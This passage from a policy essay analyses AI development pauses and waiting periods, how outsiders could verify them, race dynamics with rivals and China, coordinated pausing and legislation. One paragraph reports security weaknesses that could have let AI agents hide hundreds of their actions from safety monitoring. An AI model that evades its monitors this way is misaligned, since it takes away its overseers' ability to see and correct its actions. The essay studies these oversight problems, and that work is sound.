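Some details could weaken the rule. If a company already needs ten days to test a new model before its researchers may use it, a 14-day wait adds only four days. A company could also improve its model in steps each too small to count as advancing the frontier. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to decide how large an increase is significant and add up the small steps. The law would also have to cover competitors, or a rival could pay for access to a company's new model and use it for research before the company itself was allowed to.

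The proposal has some appeal for supporters of faster development because it restricts only one use of a model. During the wait, a company could still sell the model to hospitals and software firms if it was otherwise safe to release. Customers would lose only the benefits of getting later models sooner. With a 90-day wait those losses could be large, so the extra time would have to reduce the chance of a disaster enough to outweigh them.

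### Can outsiders verify a pause?

OpenAI disclosed its two-week August halt after it had ended. It announced the September halt while it was under way, but training resumed on 1 October and the company did not say so publicly until 23 October. People outside the company could not have checked these dates, and for those three weeks they might reasonably have thought that its strongest models were still idle.

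Anthropic's delay is harder to verify. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that a large pretraining run didn't start in November, but confirming a delay would also require knowing that the run would otherwise have started then. A company whose chips arrive late, or whose data aren't ready, could present an ordinary scheduling delay as caution. Tech Trenches, which makes this criticism most forcefully, still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

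A developer could make its claimed delays easier to verify by telling its evaluators the planned dates of its large training runs several months ahead, and explaining any change to those dates. The evaluators would only have to publish whether a claimed delay was real, not the dates.

Large training runs are easier to verify than most things a developer does. They occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks and use a great deal of electricity, which is why OpenAI suggested in 2023 that both be tracked. Outsiders would find a waiting period much harder to check, because a new model can do useful research on a small share of the company's computers, and data on chip and electricity use would not reveal who was using which model or for what purpose.

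Checking compliance during the 14 days may not be very difficult for someone inside the company. Suppose the company logs every research job, and 1% of the jobs in that period use the new model in a forbidden way. An evaluator who examined 300 jobs at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This works only if the logs are complete. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will check compliance, log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log. METR's team at Anthropic seems well placed to check compliance and keep the log.

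When a halt ends because a problem has been repaired, someone also needs to check that the repair works. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the weaknesses METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI earlier in the year could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The repairs may well work, but OpenAI set the conditions for ending its halt and was also the only one to judge whether it had met them.

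### Work that goes on during the wait

The exemption for safety research is necessary because studying the new model is one of the main reasons to wait, but it is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. OpenAI lists better reward models among its alignment techniques because they can detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. Reward models score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so one that is better at detecting when an agent has cheated on a programming task will also train the agent to program better. A company that built one during the waiting period could honestly call it safety research and still use it to make the next model more capable.

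At present Anthropic draws this line itself. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which side a project falls on. It might help to judge projects by how their results are used. For example, a company could let the new model work on anything its researchers call safety, but keep whatever the model produced out of the next training run until the wait was over. This would delay some useful safety measures by a few weeks, so the evaluator would need the power to make exceptions.

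Ideas and computing power also accumulate during a delay. When Anthropic postpones a pretraining run, its researchers keep looking for better methods, and the chips can run experiments or serve customers. A run that starts in January may therefore produce a better model than one started in November would have. Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same objection to limits based on perplexity.

Lifland (2026) tries to estimate the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI research accelerates itself. The first milestone in the table is an AI as good as the best human researchers at AI research, which would fully automate that work. The second is an AI that could do almost all white-collar jobs.

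| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In his model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If he is roughly right, continued research cancels out more than nine tenths of the delay.

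All of these figures are medians from very wide distributions. Those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts also missed in both directions. But the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the number of weeks, since an error in the overall pace would affect them all.

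Anthropic used the delay in pretraining to secure its systems, so the delay had a purpose even if the estimate of two to three days is right. A thief who can't copy the weights in January is kept out whether the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by three days or six weeks. But given the estimate, nobody should count the delay as six more weeks for society to prepare.

### Whether the measures are large enough

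Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. Lifland estimates that even the 90-day wait would gain about five months at most, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait about four weeks. If the time gained grew in proportion to the wait, it would take a wait of roughly seven months to gain a full year before nearly all white-collar work is automated. Amodei also wants the government to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. That might add much more time, but nobody can say how much until the thresholds exist.

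Lifland supports the waiting period and wants a longer one, but he prefers capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research to blocking individual models. He worries that blocking would require regulators to make contested judgments about each model while the science of risk assessment is still poor. A cap avoids most of those judgments. It also addresses the accumulation of ideas during a delay, because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. Like the waiting period, however, a cap creates a problem for safety research, which also needs computing power. Regulators would have to either exempt safety research and decide what qualifies, or let it shrink along with other AI research.

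Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how long it would take to make the risk very small. Amodei thinks developers can do this with the right choices. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks many years of slower progress are necessary. If that is true, 14 days and 90 days are both far too short, and the choice between them matters less than whether they lead to something longer. He does value Anthropic's experiment as practice.

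He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time to negotiate an international slowdown. This is closer to an open-ended stop than anything a developer has done, but he would end the pause if the negotiations failed and China was determined to race. He would then resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China.

Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do. So thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone, and suspects that he would not.

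If Amodei would accept a pause that everyone joined, he and Lifland disagree mostly about whether such an agreement is possible. If he would refuse even then, they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Diplomacy can't settle that question. Evidence might, but people who propose a stop need to specify which evidence would count. Lifland's standard is high confidence that developers know how to build dangerous AI systems safely, while Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that this can't be done. A developer could be somewhere between those two beliefs for years. During that time, Lifland would have it wait, and Amodei would have it continue at a slower pace.

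## Holding back while competitors continue

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI before anyone else does. AI companies make a similar argument about one another, and some of their safety frameworks let them relax a safeguard if competitors don't use it. If the argument is right, a careful developer can increase the danger by holding back.

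### Four premises and a calculation

The argument depends on four premises:

1. Other developers will continue if the careful one stops.
2. They are less careful, so their models are more likely to cause a disaster.
3. The first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system largely determines how things turn out.
4. A developer at the front influences how the others behave, and loses some of that influence if it falls behind.

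Suppose that only the first developer to arrive matters, and that a developer is sure to arrive first if it continues. Its model then carries a 5% risk of disaster. If it holds back to work on safety, its own risk falls to 1%, but a rival whose model carries an 8% risk arrives first with probability *q*. The total risk from holding back is

0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 0.08 × *q* = 0.01 + 0.07*q*.

This is below 5% as long as *q* is below 4/7, or about 57%. So the developer should hold back even if the more dangerous rival is just as likely to arrive first. The table shows how this limit changes with the other two numbers.

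| Own risk after holding back | Rival's risk | Holding back is safer unless the rival's chance of arriving first exceeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5% | No limit |
| 1% | 8% | 57% |
| 1% | 20% | 21% |
| 4% | 8% | 25% |
| 4% | 20% | 6% |

The argument is strongest when the rival is reckless and the delay does little for safety, and it fails if the rival is no more dangerous than the developer would be if it hurried.

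The calculation slightly understates the case for holding back, because it assumes that a developer who continues will arrive first, and no developer can be sure of that. If the rival had a 20% chance of arriving first even if the developer continued, continuing would carry a 5.6% risk, and the limit would rise from 57% to about 66%.

The third premise matters even more. If a second powerful system can cause a disaster as easily as the first, the developer adds its own risk to the rival's regardless of who is first, so holding back is always safer. The chance of at least one disaster is then 12.6% if the developer continues and 8.9% if it holds back. People who accept the third premise usually assume that the winner would gain enough power to stop or outmatch everyone else. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but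 he thinks Amodei has asserted more than demonstrated that the winner would gain such power. A small lead in models does not obviously bring military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too. And if AI becomes powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

### How close the rivals are

In the main example, the deciding factor is the rival's chance of arriving first, which depends on the length of the delay relative to the developer's lead. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than a few months among American companies.

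Suppose the rival is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to six months behind. A six-week delay gives it a 23% chance of arriving first, and the total risk is 2.6%. The developer could wait about three and a half months before holding back became the more dangerous choice. But this assumes that the wait reduces the developer's own risk to 1%. If six weeks of work reduces it only to 4.5%, the delay helps only if the rival's chance of arriving first is below 14%. Since that chance is 23%, the delay does more harm than good.

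Delaying a model's release probably reduces a developer's lead less than delaying its training, because the developer can keep using the model in its own research. Amodei thinks that holding back Mythos used up much of Anthropic's lead, but three months after the model's general release, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described Anthropic as winning the race. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expected other companies to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

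Competitors continued during Anthropic's latest delay, which postponed a training run planned for November. On 18 November, Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, which Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched* describes as a model for software engineering, research and cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims that the model ranks third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, just behind larger and slower models.

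This is good evidence for the first premise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic lost its position because of the delay. Google would presumably have launched Neon anyway. A pretraining run that began in November would not have produced a finished model that month either, so any harm the delay did to Anthropic's position will become visible only in 2027.

There is much less evidence that American rivals are more dangerous. Google says Neon has the same protections against severe misuse as its larger Carbon model, and the company planned to give a special cybersecurity version only to trusted defenders. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September. Either company may be less careful than Anthropic, but nobody has published a measurement that would justify putting one developer's risk at 5% and another's at 8%.

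Every developer can also make the same argument about the others. If two companies each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 8%, both will continue, although at most one of them can be right. A humble developer should be suspicious of an estimate that implies it is more careful than its competitors and also justifies doing what is best for its revenue.

### The gap to Chinese models

The second premise has somewhat better support when the competitor is Chinese. In February 2025, Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reported Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested, because it did nothing to block dangerous biological information. But this was a competitor's test of a now-old model, so it is weak evidence about Chinese models in late 2026.

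Chinese developers, however, are further behind the leading American company than its American rivals are. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Associated Press. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's average of about seven, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months before release. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Competition from China is therefore a weak argument against a six-week delay, but a much better one against a halt of a year or more.

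If American developers paused, their lead might also shrink by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese developers progress partly by following them. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which should give them a lead of around 13 months. It attributes about 6.5 months of China's catching up to distillation.

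If this is right, a Chinese company that caught up during an American pause would then lose most of these advantages. If American companies instead delayed each model's release by six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

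The estimate of 6.5 months rests on little evidence, and the comparison with cycling doesn't cover theft, since someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to wait for its release. Anthropic says new protections have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Still, these figures are a good reason to doubt that China would simply overtake an American industry that slowed down for a few months.

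### The race to the top

Amodei answers the competitor argument by proposing to compete and be careful at the same time. He says the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI, and he objects to treating it as fixed. In what he calls the race to the top, a successful company shows that a safety measure is practical, and others copy the measure because they want the same employees, customers and reputation.

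Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this but worries that some candidates may praise the practice mainly because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters.

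There is some evidence that competitors copy Anthropic. Anthropic notes that some companies have adopted similar safety frameworks and added biological-weapons filters like its own. OpenAI promised access for embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But companies might have taken some of these steps anyway, and most of them require a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Competition can also reward companies for being less cautious. According to Constantin, Amodei says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

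The fourth premise comes from this theory. If holding back ended Anthropic's influence and so raised the rival's risk from 8% to 12%, the limit in the main example would fall from 57% to 36%. Influence can also favour holding back. If the rival copied the delay and this cut its risk from 8% to 4%, holding back would be safer whoever arrived first. The race to the top is therefore a reason to keep going only if competitors learn more from a leader's success than from its restraint. The theory's next serious test will be whether another company adopts something as expensive as Anthropic's six-week delay.

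Amodei admits that staying in front also speeds up the race. Thezvi thinks this is a bad bargain because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards, and he considers even Anthropic's own safeguards far from adequate. If the added pressure made the risk from continuing 6% instead of 5%, the limit would rise from 57% to 71%. Amodei told his critics in October that the strategy works only at the frontier, but he wrote in a footnote to his November essay that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't the leader. A company could therefore give up the lead and still keep some influence.

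Stopping entirely would be different, because a company with no current models would have little to show its competitors and would soon lose the income that pays for its safety research. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it leaves open what companies should do if they could all stop together.

In early 2025, Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give the United States a two-year lead over China, part of which it could use for safety work. He feared that if the two countries were level, neither would be able to slow down. A lead of 6 to 12 months gives American developers less time for that work, and according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts this as a limit on how much democracies can slow down by themselves.

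### Pausing to get an agreement

The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. Lifland considers many years of slower progress necessary, and no country has a lead that long. He therefore thinks the United States will probably need an agreement with China, however carefully American companies behave. He recommends an immediate pause, which would gain time for negotiations and help convince China that the United States is serious.

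Suppose the risk is 20% if development continues without an agreement and 5% with one. If a pause fails to bring an agreement, the United States resumes with a smaller lead, and the risk is 22%. A pause then reduces the risk if the chance of an agreement is above 2/17, or about 12%. This calculation leaves out the benefits lost during the pause. Someone whose views are closer to Amodei's might put the risk at 5% without an agreement, 3% with one and 8% after a failed pause. A pause would then reduce the risk only if the chance of an agreement were above 60%.

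These figures, which neither Lifland nor Amodei gives, show why two people with the same view of China could disagree about a pause. Someone who thinks the present course is very dangerous should be willing to seek an agreement even if the chance of reaching one is small.

Public statements in September made an agreement between the US and China to slow down look unlikely. Kumari reports that Trump opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that China called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". But before the end of the month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so their public statements did not fully reflect what they would accept.

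### Who gains from a slower race

Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because they are already winning. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the requirements Amodei wants, and that models with published weights may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also claims that METR gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually end up controlling the regulation meant for them.

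This criticism is strongest for requirements with a high fixed cost. Tests and audits that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but 10% if it earns $500 million. Amodei would apply his proposed law only to frontier companies, which would spare small ones this cost until they become good enough to compete.

Other rules could help challengers. If the leader reaches a shared capability limit in January, a challenger reaches it in June, and regulators lift it in September, the two start the next stage together and the leader loses its five-month lead. A waiting period of the same length for everyone would leave their order unchanged. Regulators can therefore make the rules favour incumbents less by choosing shared limits, paying for part of the testing and letting someone other than the leading companies write the rules.

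Karpf objects instead to letting the companies regulate themselves. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can lead companies to neglect safety, and he thinks the present race is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company's prospects depend on the pace he proposes to set.

Self-interest doesn't make Anthropic's argument for slowing down wrong. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Prospectuses routinely list even unlikely risks, so this warning is only modest evidence of a real sacrifice.

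### Ways to hold back together

If the rival in the main example also held back and reduced its risk from 8% to 2%, the total risk would be at most 2% whoever arrived first. Neither company would need to know how far ahead it was. Each would still be tempted to continue while the other waited, so an arrangement for both to hold back has to give each a reason to comply.

A company can promise to slow down if all its rivals do. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic made such a pledge in June and would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse to slow down. The arrangements in the table are different ways of trying to deal with such a rival.

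| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (a proposal) | Developers that join, or all frontier developers if a law requires it | Public pressure, contracts or the law |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed, morally but not legally | Reputation and political pressure |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier companies, if Congress passes it | An agency that could block training, internal use or release |
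| The EU's AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Fines, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | Fines for breaking rules that mostly concern disclosure |
| US–China talks | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

#### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a procedure for frontier developers:

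1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers study the capability and build safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they meet stated safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Developers cannot restrict access to a model whose weights anyone can download, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish the weights of frontier models. This would confirm some of The American Conservative's fears, although it would not affect most open models, which are not at the frontier.

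The procedure removes one reason to hide a bad result, because a developer that reports one sets off a common pause instead of pausing alone and falling behind. It may also give a company that is behind its competitors a reason to report danger too readily, so someone else should check the result. Participants would also have to agree on which models are similar. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, Anthropic and Google would have had to decide under this procedure whether any of their own models were similar enough to pause.

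Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause when one company's model fails a test. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause together. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tells the others when one company's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. For the voluntary versions, Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers or giving an outside body the right to see documents and interview staff.

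The main legal obstacle to the second version is antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. An agreement to hold back products can be illegal even if the companies mean well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for the engineers' ban on competitive bidding. Alaga and Schuett think having a third party pass on the warnings could avoid some of the problem, since the companies would have less direct contact. The fourth version largely avoids the problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

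In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and he wants government support for them. The New Indian Express describes this support as an antitrust waiver that would let companies agree on limits to the rate of progress. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman says companies can start earning the public's confidence without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. He is right about safety cases and independent auditors, which a company can adopt alone, but a shared limit on the rate of progress is legally much riskier.

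The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that companies will struggle to agree on terms.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

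The accord covers more companies than Anthropic's own promises could, and auditors might help each signatory find out whether the others are being careful. Their findings would provide some of the missing evidence for or against the second premise. But the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, and a company that loses interest can leave with few consequences beyond embarrassment.

#### Legislation

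Amodei considers self-regulation insufficient because, unlike a law, it can't bind a company that refuses to cooperate. His outline would require embedded evaluators, a waiting period, risk assessments, outside testing and capability thresholds. Officials could stop a dangerous model only through a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects such decisions to be contested, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own risks.

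Diario TI adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. His outline gives no values for the thresholds, and it has no legal force until Congress acts. The article contrasts the outline with a draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, that would have overridden state laws. It cites Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI, who says Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight. Legislators should therefore pay more attention to the bills Anthropic supports than to its chief executive's essays.

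OpenAI wants its shared thresholds to keep cautious companies from falling behind, but it names nobody to enforce them. Without enforcement, the most cautious company would still be at the greatest disadvantage.

Some governments already have legal powers to restrict AI models. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company that wants European customers has a strong reason to comply. But the Act mostly doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has much less control over a model that an American company uses only internally.

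From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, as California's SB 53 already does. Neither state requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. These laws make it easier to see which companies are careful, but a company that discloses a dangerous plan may still be free to carry it out.

#### Talks between the United States and China

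None of these laws can make a Chinese company stop work in China. After Trump met Xi in September, the American government announced the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). So far, the two countries have committed to talk, and their developers remain free to continue. OpenAI has also called for international standards to overcome countries' reluctance to act alone, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

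Amodei suggests seeking agreement with China in four steps, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The first should be the easiest, because neither country gives up much by keeping such weapons from terrorists. A limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to verify. The New Indian Express compares it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Satellite images can be used to count missiles, but they don't show whether a data centre is building a better model or answering users' questions. Inspectors could count chips more easily, which is an argument for Lifland's preferred cap on computing power.

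The same article describes a model, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two countries. Depending on the size of the lead, the value of winning and the harm from losing control, both countries pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up. Amodei's plan assumes the last case, and he wants export controls on chips to keep China from catching up. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't change how harmful it thinks a catastrophe would be. Chip controls might still delay China, but they can't replace evidence that persuades China that a catastrophe would hurt it too. Both countries could provide some of that evidence by reporting their worst failures through an incident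 channel.
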